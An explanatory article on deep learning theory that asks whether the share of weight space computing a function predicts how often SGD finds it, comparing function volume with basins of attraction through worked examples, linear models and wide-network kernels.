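# Basin of attraction as a proxy for the probability that an optimiser finds a function

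## Background: many functions fit the same data, and training picks one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. When the network is large, many functions give the right answers on the examples but differ on other inputs, and training ends at one of them. Could somebody predict which one without running the training?

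One common answer is that training finds each function with a probability roughly proportional to how much of the space of possible settings corresponds to it. People often put this in terms of basins of attraction, assuming that a function that fills more of the space also has a larger basin, the set of starting points from which training leads to it. This would be convenient if true, because researchers can study size before any training happens.

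### Weights, loss and gradient descent

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, which here include the constants that engineers call biases. A network consists of simple units in layers. The most common kind of unit, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. An image enters as a list of pixel values, each layer feeds the next, and the last layer produces an answer, such as a number whose sign means "odd digit" or "even digit". The number of layers, the number of units and the connections between them stay fixed, and together they are called the architecture.

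Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the other ingredients as data, an objective and a learning rule. The objective is usually a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones on the training data. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. If θ stands for the full list of weights and L(θ) for the loss, one step is

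θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here ∇L, the gradient, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η, the learning rate, scales the step. Computing the gradient over all the training data is slow, so in practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, used batches of 32 images and a learning rate of 0.01 in their basic experiment, both ordinary values. "Optimiser" is the general word for SGD and its variants.

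Practitioners draw the starting weights for descent at random, typically each from a bell curve centred on zero. The distribution they draw from is called the initialisation distribution. Since the starting weights and the order of the batches are both random, two runs with the same architecture and data can end at different weights, and possibly at different functions. The question is therefore how probable each function is, meaning how often it would result if one trained the same network many times.

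### More weights than examples

A network is overparameterised when it has many more weights than training examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that such a network can fit even random labels. They replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. A network with about 1.65 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but it scored 9.78% on new images, about what guessing gives. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images and classified 85.75% of new images correctly.

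They also showed that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can assign any labels to n examples of d numbers each. For 10,000 images of 784 pixels, that is 20,784 weights, which is very few by current standards.

Generalisation means doing well on examples outside the training set, and the older theory of it is of limited help here. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that this theory gets its guarantees by restricting the class of functions a learning method can return. If the class is limited enough, then with sufficient data the error on the training set is close to the error on new data for every function in the class at once, and it hardly matters which of the well-fitting functions the method returns. There is no such guarantee for a class that can fit random labels. Many functions in such a class fit the training data perfectly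 but disagree on new data, so how well the network generalises depends on which of them the training procedure picks.

Some modern networks, however, have far more training data than weights. A survey of 257 language models in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports a median of 1,040 training tokens (word fragments) per weight for models of the standard dense design with 1 to 10 billion weights.

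### Functions as strings of labels

To count how often training finds each function, Mingard and colleagues need to tell whether two trained networks compute the same one. They compare the labels each network gives on a fixed test set, because comparing the networks on every possible image is infeasible. Their tasks have two labels, 0 and 1, so they represent each function as a string of zeros and ones.

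With three test images there are eight possible strings, from 000 to 111. Each additional image doubles the number, so 100 test images give 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. The main experiment uses images of handwritten digits, with even digits labelled 0 and odd digits labelled 1. There are 10,000 training images and 100 test images. The network has two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 1,024 units each, which makes about 1.85 million weights. Such a network can produce practically any of the 1.3 × 10^30 strings on the test images while classifying every training image correctly.

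Nearly all of those strings are useless. Only one matches all the true labels, and fewer than 170,000 contain three errors or fewer, while more than half contain between 47 and 53 errors. If training were equally likely to pick any string, the trained network would do no better on the test set than random guessing. Trained networks do far better than that, so something must make the probabilities extremely uneven.

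Labels on a test set describe a function only coarsely. Two networks that agree on the 100 test images count as the same function even if they disagree on the next image, and a larger test set would separate them. For a very small problem, the labels can cover every possible input. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network whose input is seven binary digits. Only 128 inputs exist, so a string of 128 labels describes the function completely. There are 2^128 such strings, and their network, with two hidden layers of 40 units, can express almost all of them.

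### From weights to functions

An optimiser changes a network's weights, but the properties that matter, such as how well the network generalises, are properties of the function it computes. Valle Pérez and colleagues named the link between weights and functions the parameter-function map. It takes a setting of the weights, θ, to the function f_θ that the network computes with those weights.

The map is many-to-one, and a very small network is enough to show it. Suppose the input is a single number x and there are two hidden ReLU units, with the output

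2 · max(0, 3x + 1) − 5 · max(0, x − 4)

Swapping the two units, along with all their weights, changes every value in the list of weights. This gives a different point in weight space, but the sum is the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this and many other operations that change the weights but not the function. Rescaling is another such operation. Multiplying the numbers going into the first unit by 10 and dividing the one coming out by 10 turns the first term into 0.2 · max(0, 30x + 10), which equals 2 · max(0, 3x + 1) for every x. Any positive factor works in place of 10, so a whole curve of settings computes the same function.

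The redundancy grows quickly with size. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, explain that a hidden layer of d units allows d! reorderings (d × (d − 1) × … × 1) and one free scale factor per unit. For a layer of 1,024 units, the number of reorderings has 2,640 digits. Deng, Shen and Xiong also proved that, apart from reordering and rescaling, no sufficiently regular transformation of a ReLU network's whole weight space always preserves the function.

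Reordering and rescaling are possible whatever function the network computes, so they do not by themselves explain why one function should correspond to more of the weight space than another. Other ways of changing the weights without changing the labels depend on the function. If a unit outputs zero on every image in the data, its outgoing weight can take any value without changing any label. More generally, a label flips only when the network's output crosses a threshold, so a small change to the weights usually leaves the whole string of labels unchanged. Each string therefore corresponds to a region of weight space with some volume, and these regions can differ in size. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) uses the term "neutral space" for the set of weights that compute one function. The term comes from evolutionary biology, where many different genotypes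 can produce the same phenotype.

### Random weights that happen to fit

We can turn those regions into a prediction about training without training any networks. We draw a full set of weights from the initialisation distribution and check the resulting network on the training examples. If it gets any of them wrong, we discard it; otherwise, we record its labels on the test set. We repeat this until we have kept enough networks to count.

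As an invented example, suppose that 2,000 out of a million random networks label every training image correctly. On three test images, 1,400 of those networks give the string 011, 400 give 010, and the other 200 are spread over the remaining six strings. The share of 011 among random networks that fit the training data is then 70%. The training data only removed networks that didn't fit it, so among the functions that fit, 011 was 3.5 times as common as 010 both before and after the removal.

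This is Bayesian conditioning. The prior is the frequency of each function among all random networks, and the posterior is its frequency among the networks that fit the training data. Doing this directly is feasible only for very small training sets, because the chance that random weights fit every example quickly becomes negligible as the set grows, so researchers mostly use approximations.

The assumption is that training ends at a given function about as often as that function turns up among random weights that fit the data. In an early version that they labelled informal, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote that SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly". A comment under the online post *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian* gives an argument for the assumption based on ignorance of the optimiser. In an overparameterised network, the best weights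 form a long ridge rather than a single peak. Someone who knows only that the optimiser starts at random weights might as well guess that it ends at a random draw from the starting distribution, restricted to the ridge.

SGD may not find functions in proportion to the volume of weight settings that compute them, because it does not draw weights at random and discard those that fail to fit the data. It starts from weights that almost certainly fail to fit the data and moves them downhill, and its update rule contains no term for how many settings compute a given function. Two regions of equal size could be reached by very different numbers of training runs if the slopes around them lead mostly into one. Many researchers think networks generalise mainly because gradient descent has biases of this kind. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes that as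 the prevailing view, but the dispute is still open.

If the assumption holds, researchers could study what a trained network is likely to do from its architecture, initialisation distribution and data, ignoring the details of the optimiser. An engineer who wanted networks to learn different functions would know to change the architecture before adjusting the learning rate. The assumption would also help with functions that training almost never finds. A million training runs will probably miss a function that comes up once in a billion, but an estimate of how much of weight space it fills might still give its probability.

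The post *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian* recommends this line of research to people who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend, because they need to predict how networks will behave in new situations. A network that behaves well on all its training data but badly elsewhere has learned one of the many functions that fit that data. If the optimiser finds functions roughly in proportion to the volume of weight space they fill, we can use that volume to estimate how often training would produce such a function.

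## Function volume, basin of attraction and optimiser probability

The share of weight space that computes a function and the share of training runs that end at that function are both probabilities, and Mingard and colleagues give a formula for each.

### The formulas

The simplest formula involves no training and no data, only random weights:

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] P_par(θ) dθ

M is the parameter-function map. 1[M(θ) = f] equals 1 if a network with weights θ computes f and 0 otherwise. P_par(θ) is the density of the initialisation distribution at θ. The integral adds up the probability of all weight settings that compute f, wherever in the space they lie. The result, called the function volume of f, is the chance that a freshly initialised network computes f.

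The training data, S, come in through Bayes' rule:

P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

P(S|f) is 1 if f labels every example in S correctly and 0 otherwise. P(S) is the sum of P(f) over all functions that fit S, which is the chance that random weights fit the data. For the string 011 in the earlier invented example, P(f) is 0.0014, P(S) is 0.002 and P_B(f|S) is 0.7. Since P(S) is the same for every function, P_B only rescales the volumes of the fitting functions to sum to one.

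The formula for training also has to include the optimiser:

P_OPT(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[M(θ_f) = f] P_OPT(θ_f|θ_i, S) P̃_par(θ_i) dθ_i dθ_f

θ_i denotes the initial weights and θ_f the final ones (the subscript f means "final", not the function f). P̃_par is the distribution of the initial weights, and it may differ from P_par. P_OPT(θ_f|θ_i, S) is the probability that the optimiser, started at θ_i and trained on S, stops at θ_f. The double integral adds up the probability of every pair of initial and final weights for which the final weights compute f. To estimate it, Mingard and colleagues typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment and counted how often each function came up.

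Mingard and colleagues interpret P_B(f|S) as the "basin volume" of f. They interpret the optimiser probability for SGD as f's "basin of attraction", which they define loosely as a measure of the starting weights from which the optimiser converges to f with high probability. Once we fix a few details, a function's optimiser probability equals the size of its basin of attraction by definition. The similar names make this easy to confuse with the claim that functions with more volume have larger basins of attraction, which is about how training behaves and could be false.

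### Why basin size equals optimiser probability

The term "basin of attraction" comes from the study of dynamical systems, which change over time by a fixed rule. In the lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (revised 2001), a point belongs to the basin of a set A if repeatedly applying the rule eventually brings it as close to A as one likes and keeps it there. *The Basins Zoo* (Wagemakers, 2025) introduces the idea with a coin toss. The initial kick determines which side lands up, so each side's basin is the set of kicks that produce it. If the kicks are random, the chance of heads is the share of kicks that lie in the basin of heads. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) calls this share "basin stability" and likewise interprets it as the probability that a random start converges to a given outcome.

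The same reasoning works for a network if the optimiser is deterministic. Let T(θ_i) be the weights at which training stops when it starts from θ_i. All the probability in P_OPT(θ_f|θ_i, S) then sits on that one point, and the formula shrinks to

P_OPT(f|S) = ∫ 1[M(T(θ_i)) = f] P̃_par(θ_i) dθ_i

The probability that an optimiser finds a function f is the size of the set of starting weights that training sends to f, measured by the distribution those weights are drawn from. Deriving this requires no facts about neural networks.

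Physicists who study packed particles use this identity to measure basin volumes. Hagh, Liu and Nagel (2026), in *Basin-volume distributions in monodisperse particle packings and their role in memory formation*, placed soft spheres at random positions in a simulated box and let them push each other apart until the energy reached a local minimum. They did this about two billion times with 67 spheres. They took the fraction of starts that ended in a given arrangement as the volume of its basin. Mingard and colleagues did the same counting with trained networks.

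Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, write that the measure of the starting weights that lead to a behaviour corresponds "almost exactly" to the probability that SGD produces it. The correspondence is not exact because of several details of real training.

SGD takes its batches in random order, so one start can lead to different functions. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) put all the random choices of a run into a single variable, ξ. Once ξ is fixed, the outcome depends only on the starting weights. Each ξ therefore has its own set of basins, and a function's optimiser probability is the average size of its basin over all ξ. Different sets of basins can give the same average. If f1 and f2 each result from half of all runs, half of the starts may always lead to f1 and the rest to f2, or every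 start may lead to either function with equal chance. In the second case, no start leads to f1 with high probability, so on the loose definition f1 would have no basin. Defining basin size as the average over ξ avoids this.

Training can be very sensitive to small changes in the weights. Kwok and colleagues made two copies of a network early in training, changed as little as one weight in one of them, and trained both with the same ξ. The copies reliably diverged. The researchers measured divergence by the distance between weights, the loss between the two solutions and the similarity of their internal activity, so we cannot tell from this how often the copies would disagree on test labels.

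Mingard and colleagues discard runs that fail to reach 100% training accuracy within a set number of iterations. If the basin of f1 has size 0.5, the basin of f2 has size 0.3 and the remaining 0.2 of starting points fail, the shares among the counted runs are 0.625 and 0.375, and the ratio between the two functions is unchanged. A tighter limit on iterations would change the ratio if it cut off slow runs that lead mostly to one of the functions. The learning rate also affects which starting points succeed. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) shows that in matrix factorisation, a simpler problem than network training, the set of starting points that converge has a fractal boundary when the step size is near the largest workable value.

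Changing the initialisation distribution changes each basin's measure but not its location. If P̃_par differs from P_par, a gap between P_B and P_OPT may therefore come from the distributions and not from the optimiser. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reasonable choices of distribution barely affect P(f) in ReLU networks, but this evidence is about untrained networks and doesn't show what happens to basins. We can't avoid the choice by using ordinary volume, which treats all weights alike, because it can be infinite. Scherlis and Belrose found regions of similar behaviour where this happens, for instance because some pixels are blank in every image used for the comparison, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value.

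The basin a starting point belongs to also depends on when training stops. In the basic experiments of Mingard and colleagues, training stops after the first epoch (a full pass through the training data) with no training errors. In others, it continues, for example until the network has completed 64 epochs without an error. The loss can keep falling and the weights can keep changing during those extra epochs, so a run may first fit the data with f1 and later end at f2. Its starting point is then in the basin of f1 under the first rule but in the basin of f2 under the second.

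Finally, a basin depends on the optimiser as well as on the loss. Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, compared a very accurate simulation of steepest descent with FIRE, a faster method common in packing research. With more than about 64 disks, the two methods almost never reached the same minimum from the same start. Changing the optimiser may affect the sizes of basins less than it affects which starts belong to them. Hagh and colleagues ran FIRE and steepest descent from identical starts with 13 and with 67 spheres. The two methods could reach different arrangements from the same start, but the frequencies of the arrangements agreed to within counting error. Basin sizes may still depend somewhat on the optimiser, because Suryadevara and colleagues found that the faster methods reached minima with lower average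 energy.

### What the basin of a function contains

The low-loss weights of a large network look quite different from what the word "basin" suggests, which is a separate bowl for each function, with one lowest point. Stable packings roughly fit that picture. *Calculations of the Structure of Basin Volumes for Mechanically Stable Packings* (Ashwin, Blawzdziewicz and colleagues, 2011) describes them as discrete points in the space of particle positions.

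Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proved that every sublevel set of the loss is connected and unbounded for a class of very wide networks. A sublevel set contains all the weights whose loss is at or below some level, so if it is connected, a path joins any two of its points without the loss rising above that level. The theorem covers networks whose first hidden layer has twice as many units as there are training examples, or 20,000 units for 10,000 images. The network that Mingard and colleagues trained on digits has 1,024. Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli (2021), in *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?*, showed that solutions can be connected with much less width. Under some assumptions about the intermediate layers, the last two hidden layers need only on the order of √N units for N examples (√N is 100 for 10,000 examples). Their experiments also confirmed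 that solutions found by SGD were connected in cases that earlier conditions did not cover. According to the overview *Model Merging* (2026), researchers have joined many apparently separate minima by low-loss paths, but no general theorem covers arbitrary deep networks.

One connected low-loss region can contain many functions. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, point out that test loss varies across such regions, so networks in different parts of one region must behave differently on new data. The training loss need not rise between one function and the next, because it doesn't depend on the test labels that distinguish them. Weights that compute the same function can also be far apart, for example when the units are reordered.

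The basin of attraction of a function f is the set of all starting weights from which training reaches any weight setting that fits the data and computes f, rather than the basin of a single minimum.

### A one-dimensional example

A function's volume and the size of its basin of attraction can differ, as a hypothetical network with a single weight shows. The weight is distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The network fits all the training data only when the weight is between 0.20 and 0.30, where it computes f1, or between 0.80 and 0.81, where it computes f2.

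The function volumes are P(f1) = 0.10 and P(f2) = 0.01, which sum to P(S) = 0.11. Among random weights that fit the data, a fraction of 0.10/0.11, or about 0.91, implement f1, and about 0.09 implement f2.

Now suppose the loss has a single peak between the two intervals, at 0.55, and falls steadily towards each interval from the peak and from the outer ends. Gradient descent with small steps moves downhill, so every start below 0.55 ends at f1 and every start above it ends at f2. The basins therefore have sizes 0.55 and 0.45, and gradient descent finds the function with ten times the volume only slightly more often than the other. If the peak is at 0.35 instead, the basins have sizes 0.35 and 0.65, and gradient descent finds the function with less volume most of the time.

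| Quantity | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|
| Function volume among fitting weights, P_B | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Optimiser probability, watershed at 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Optimiser probability, watershed at 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The peak can be anywhere between 0.30 and 0.80 without changing the two intervals, so the optimiser probability of f1 can take any value in that range while P_B stays at 0.91.

The optimiser's distortion of a function is the function's optimiser probability divided by P_B, its share of the volume among fitting weights. If the distortion were 1 for every function, volume would perfectly predict how likely training is to find each one. With the peak at 0.55, the distortion is about 0.6 for f1 and about 5 for f2.

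Scherlis and Belrose write the same comparison in a form that works for any two regions A and B of low training loss:

P(end in A) / P(end in B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B)

Volume here means the probability of the region under the initialisation distribution. Density, averaged over the region, is the probability that the weights are in the region after training divided by the region's volume. Before training, it is 1 everywhere. With the peak at 0.55, the density is 0.55/0.10 = 5.5 for f1 and 0.45/0.01 = 45 for f2. The volume of f1 is 10 times that of f2, while the density of f2 is 8.2 times that of f1, so training finds f1 1.2 times as often as f2. With the peak at 0.35, the density of f2 is 18.6 times that of f1, so training finds f2 more often despite its smaller volume.

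Scherlis and Belrose do not assume that the densities are equal. They suggest a restricted form of the hypothesis, which requires only that the volume ratio outweigh the density ratio at the end of training, for suitable choices of A and B. This would be enough to predict which of two functions training finds more often, but not how much more often.

### Why geometry does not force the two to agree

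Function volume sets a lower limit on the size of the basin in one case, when training stops at the first perfect fit and we check for a fit before the first step. If f fits the data, any starting weights that already compute f stay where they are. The basin of f therefore contains all the weights that make up its function volume, so it cannot be smaller than P(f). In the one-weight example, the basin of f1 is at least 0.10 and the basin of f2 is at least 0.01.

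The slopes of the loss determine where the other 89% of the starts end up, and in a real network they determine this for practically all starts. Scherlis and Belrose estimated a chance of about one in 10^360,000,000 that random weights fall in the region around one trained language model, Pythia 31M, where its outputs stay nearly the same. This counts only the surroundings of a single solution and leaves out other weights that would do equally well. But even if one start in 10^1,000 already fitted the data, a far larger share chosen for illustration, the lower bounds on all the basins together would add up to only 10^−1,000. The optimiser could then divide the remaining starts among the basins in any proportions without violating the bounds. If basins are roughly proportional to volumes, something besides these bounds must explain it.

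The region around an end state may be a poor guide to its basin, as it is for packings of disks. Ashwin and colleagues found that each packing is surrounded by a core in which every starting point leads back to that packing. In systems of four and six disks, the volume of the core was many orders of magnitude smaller than the probability of reaching the packing. Core volume and probability were only weakly correlated, with scatter of more than 20 orders of magnitude. Most of each basin consisted of thin branches far from the packing.

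Hagh and colleagues estimated basin volumes from the width of each basin along a set of perpendicular directions through its minimum. With 89 spheres, the ratio of the true volume to this estimate varied by more than 160 orders of magnitude, even among basins of similar true volume. Neither comparison refutes the assumption for networks, because both use the region around a single end state, whereas function volume includes every weight setting that computes the function. But they do show that the shape of the landscape near a minimum can be almost no guide to the basin's size, even when counting starts gives that size exactly.

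### Other uses of the word "basin"

Much of the literature on networks uses "basin" for a region of low loss around a solution, which is neither a function's volume nor its basin of attraction. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) define it as the set of points near a trained solution whose loss is below 0.1, and say they chose this definition because the set's volume is easy to compute. They also write that a random search is more likely to land in the "attraction basin" of a good solution than of a bad one. They thus move from the low-loss region around a solution to the set of starting points that lead there, without evidence that the sizes of the two are correlated. Fan and colleagues also measure the volume of a low-loss region and call it "basin volume", but they count only the part that straight lines from the solution can reach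 without leaving the region.

Scherlis and Belrose separate the two meanings in a footnote, calling the region of similar behaviour around a solution its "neighborhood" and reserving "basin" for everything that flows towards a low-loss region. However, their next footnote calls the neighbourhoods "KL basins". Kwok and colleagues use "loss basin" to mean a low-loss region in which straight lines connect the solutions. Two networks can therefore be in different loss basins even if a curved path of low loss joins them.

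| Who | Expression | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Mingard and colleagues | "basin volume" | Function volume: all weights that compute f and fit the data |
| Mingard and colleagues | "basin of attraction" | The starts that the optimiser sends to f |
| Huang and colleagues | "basin" | Points near one solution with loss below 0.1 |
| Scherlis and Belrose | "neighborhood" | Points around one solution with similar loss or behaviour |
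| Scherlis and Belrose | "basin" | Everything that flows towards a low-loss region |
| Kwok and colleagues | "loss basin" | A low-loss region whose solutions straight lines connect |
| Dynamical systems, as in *Attraction and Repulsion* | "basin of attraction" | All starting points that approach a given set and stay near it |

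## A case where the assumption holds exactly: linear models

Function volume and optimiser probability agree exactly for linear models, although their definitions don't require it. A linear model multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds the results, so its output is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. With more weights than training examples, infinitely many settings of the weights can fit the data. Suppose the weights start from N(0, I), meaning that each comes independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and gradient descent minimises the squared error. The trained weights then have the same distribution as random weights from N(0, I) that happen to fit the data.

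Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani presented this result in *Sample-then-optimize posterior sampling for Bayesian linear models* at the NIPS workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017). According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020), it holds when the model is linear and overparameterised, the labels contain no noise, the starting weights come from the prior, and gradient descent runs until it converges.

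### Why gradient descent matches random sampling

A linear model with weights w fits the training data when Xw = y, where the rows of the matrix X are the training inputs and y is the list of labels. The gradient of the squared error is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by a number that depends on the error on that example. Every gradient step therefore moves the weights along a linear combination of the training inputs.

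This lets us split the starting weights into two parts, w₀ = u₀ + v, where u₀ is a combination of the training inputs and v is perpendicular to all of them. Training changes u₀ but never v. Since v is perpendicular to the training inputs, it has no effect on the training outputs, and exactly one combination of the inputs, u*, gives the right labels. Training ends at u* + v, or written out in full:

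w_end = w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw₀)

This end point is the perfect fit nearest to the starting point. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that neither the step size nor the use of random batches changes it, as long as training converges to a perfect fit.

Now consider random sampling. N(0, I) looks the same from every direction, so the parts u and v of a random draw are independent. Keeping only the draws that fit the data fixes u at u* and leaves the distribution of v as it was. The surviving weights are u* + v, with v distributed exactly as in gradient descent. The two procedures therefore produce every function with the same probability, and the optimiser's distortion is 1 throughout. (An exact fit to a real-valued label has probability zero, so "keeping the draws that fit" means keeping those within a small tolerance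 and letting the tolerance shrink.)

### Two weights and one example

A linear model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and is trained on a single example, x = (1, 1) with label y = 2. The model fits this example when w₁ + w₂ = 2, which is a line in the plane of weights. On the test input (1, 0), the model outputs w₁. We distinguish two functions, "positive" and "negative", by the sign of that output.

Gradient descent adds equal amounts to both weights until they sum to 2. From (0.5, −0.3) it adds 0.9 to each and ends at (1.4, 0.6), which is positive. From (−1, 1.5) it adds 0.75 to each and ends at (−0.25, 2.25), which is negative. In general, the first weight ends at

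1 + (w₁ − w₂)/2

where w₁ and w₂ are the starting values. The basin of attraction of "negative" is thus the half-plane in which w₂ exceeds w₁ by more than 2. Under N(0, I), the term (w₁ − w₂)/2 has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.707. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z, the probability of "positive" is Φ(1/0.707) = Φ(1.41) = 0.92.

Any weights on the line satisfy w₁ = 1 + (w₁ − w₂)/2. Under random sampling, the difference w₁ − w₂ is independent of the sum w₁ + w₂, so fixing the sum at 2 doesn't change the distribution of the difference. The probability is again Φ(1.41) = 0.92.

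### Changing the starting scale or the step sizes

Suppose we halve the standard deviation of the starting weights but still measure volume under N(0, I). The volume share of "positive" stays at 0.92. But the starting weights now lie closer to zero, so the end points lie closer to (1, 1), and gradient descent gives "positive" with probability Φ(2.83) = 0.998. The optimiser hasn't changed, so the discrepancy comes entirely from the mismatch between the two distributions. Measuring volume under the narrower distribution would remove it.

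Alternatively, the distributions can match while the optimiser's step size differs between directions. This happens if the start stays at N(0, I) but the second weight has four times the step size of the first. Training then adds four units to w₂ for every unit it adds to w₁, and the first weight ends at 0.4 + 0.8w₁ − 0.2w₂, which has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.825. The probability of "positive" therefore drops to Φ(0.485) = 0.69.

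| Training | Volume share of "positive" | Optimiser probability of "positive" | Distortion of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from N(0, I), equal steps | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Half the starting scale | 0.92 | 0.998 | 0.03 |
| Twice the starting scale | 0.92 | 0.76 | 3.0 |
| Second weight takes steps four times as large | 0.92 | 0.69 | 4.0 |
| First weight takes steps four times as large | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.33 |

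Halving the starting scale barely changes the probability of "positive" but makes "negative", the rarer function, about 34 times less common. This sensitivity matters more when using volume to estimate the chance of a rare function than when using it to predict the most common one.

Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, give a formula that covers unequal step sizes. Starting from zero, training reaches

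PXᵀ(XPXᵀ)⁻¹y

where P is a matrix that rescales the gradient. Equal steps lead to (1, 1) in the example, and the 1:4 steps lead to (0.4, 1.6). Unequal steps need not break the match if the starting distribution is unequal in the same way. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) gives a formula for posterior samples in which the covariance of the starting weights plays the role of P. So if the second weight also started with four times the variance of the first, and we measured volume under that distribution, both probabilities would be 0.67. What the exact match requires is that step sizes be proportional to starting variances.

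When the labels are noisy, the training objective has to change. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) describes a method that it credits to Papandreou and Yuille (2010). The method adds random noise to the targets and a penalty for moving the parameters away from their random starting values. Minimising the combined loss gives an exact posterior sample.

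The choice of loss also matters. Classifiers often minimise a logistic loss, which keeps falling as the outputs grow, so no finite weights minimise it. Gunasekar and colleagues recount a result by Soudry and colleagues that on separable data, gradient descent sends the weights to infinity in the direction of the classifier with the widest margin between the classes. In the example, suppose fitting only requires w₁ + w₂ > 0. The fitting weights fill a half-plane, and three quarters of them by volume are "positive". If training takes tiny steps and stops at the first fit, 62.5% of runs end "positive", because half of the starts already fit and the rest stop at the boundary, where w₁ is as likely to be negative as positive. If training never stops, that share tends to 100%. In ordinary classification, therefore, volume does not exactly match the probability of finding a function, even for a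 linear model with matched initialisation.

### Very wide networks

A neural network with hidden layers isn't linear in its weights, and the projection argument fails once weights multiply each other, as they do in matrix factorisation. In a very wide network, however, each weight moves so little during training that the network behaves almost like a linear model. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that for a small enough learning rate, training stays close to that of the approximation

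f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n as the width n grows. The gradient ∇f(x, θ₀) takes the place of the input x in the linear model. One might expect the exact match to carry over, but it generally doesn't, even at infinite width.

The explanation uses two kernels, which are functions that take a pair of inputs and return a number. The output of a wide random network is a sum of many small random terms, so over random draws of the weights it follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and the outputs on several inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process, and the one that describes wide random networks is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). Its kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance between the outputs on x and x′, so K determines the function volumes.

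Gradient descent depends on the neural tangent kernel, or NTK:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x, θ₀)·∇f(x′, θ₀)

This measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x. At infinite width it stays constant throughout training.

With a single training example x₁ labelled y, and with f₀ as the random initial function, the two procedures give

random sampling: f₀(x) + [K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁)] · (y − f₀(x₁))

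gradient descent: f₀(x) + [Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁)] · (y − f₀(x₁))

The upper formula gives functions with the same distribution as random functions that fit the example. Both formulas correct the error on x₁ and change the output at x by a fraction of that correction. In the two-weight model with equal step sizes, K and Θ are the same and the fraction is 1/2. If the second weight has a larger step size, the fraction stays at 1/2 for K but becomes 1/5 for Θ. K and Θ also differ in infinitely wide networks trained with ordinary gradient descent.

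He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trace the difference between the kernels to the earlier layers. All the weights contribute to Θ, because training moves all of them. The last layer contributes K, and the earlier layers add to it. But the initial function has only the variance that K describes. Training can therefore change the function in ways that have no matching variation at initialisation, whereas in the linear model the initial function already varies fully in every direction that training can use.

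A network with one hidden ReLU layer and no biases shows the size of the effect. Under NTK scaling, every weight is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and fixed factors keep the outputs at variance 1 for inputs of length 1. Suppose the network is trained on one input with label 1 and tested on a perpendicular input. For K, the fraction is 1/π, or 0.32. The first layer doubles Θ on the training input but adds nothing between perpendicular inputs, so the fraction for Θ is 0.16. The chance of a positive output on the test input is 0.63 under random sampling and 0.57 under gradient descent. This gap is modest, but extra width doesn't remove it. The effect on real tasks has to be measured, as researchers have done for handwritten digits.

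Lee and colleagues conclude that wide networks trained in this way are not samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model. They note a possible exception when the two kernels are proportional, which happens if the network has identity activations and no biases. The trained networks also match posterior samples if training changes only the last layer, leaving the earlier layers as a fixed random transformation of the input, because Θ then reduces to K.

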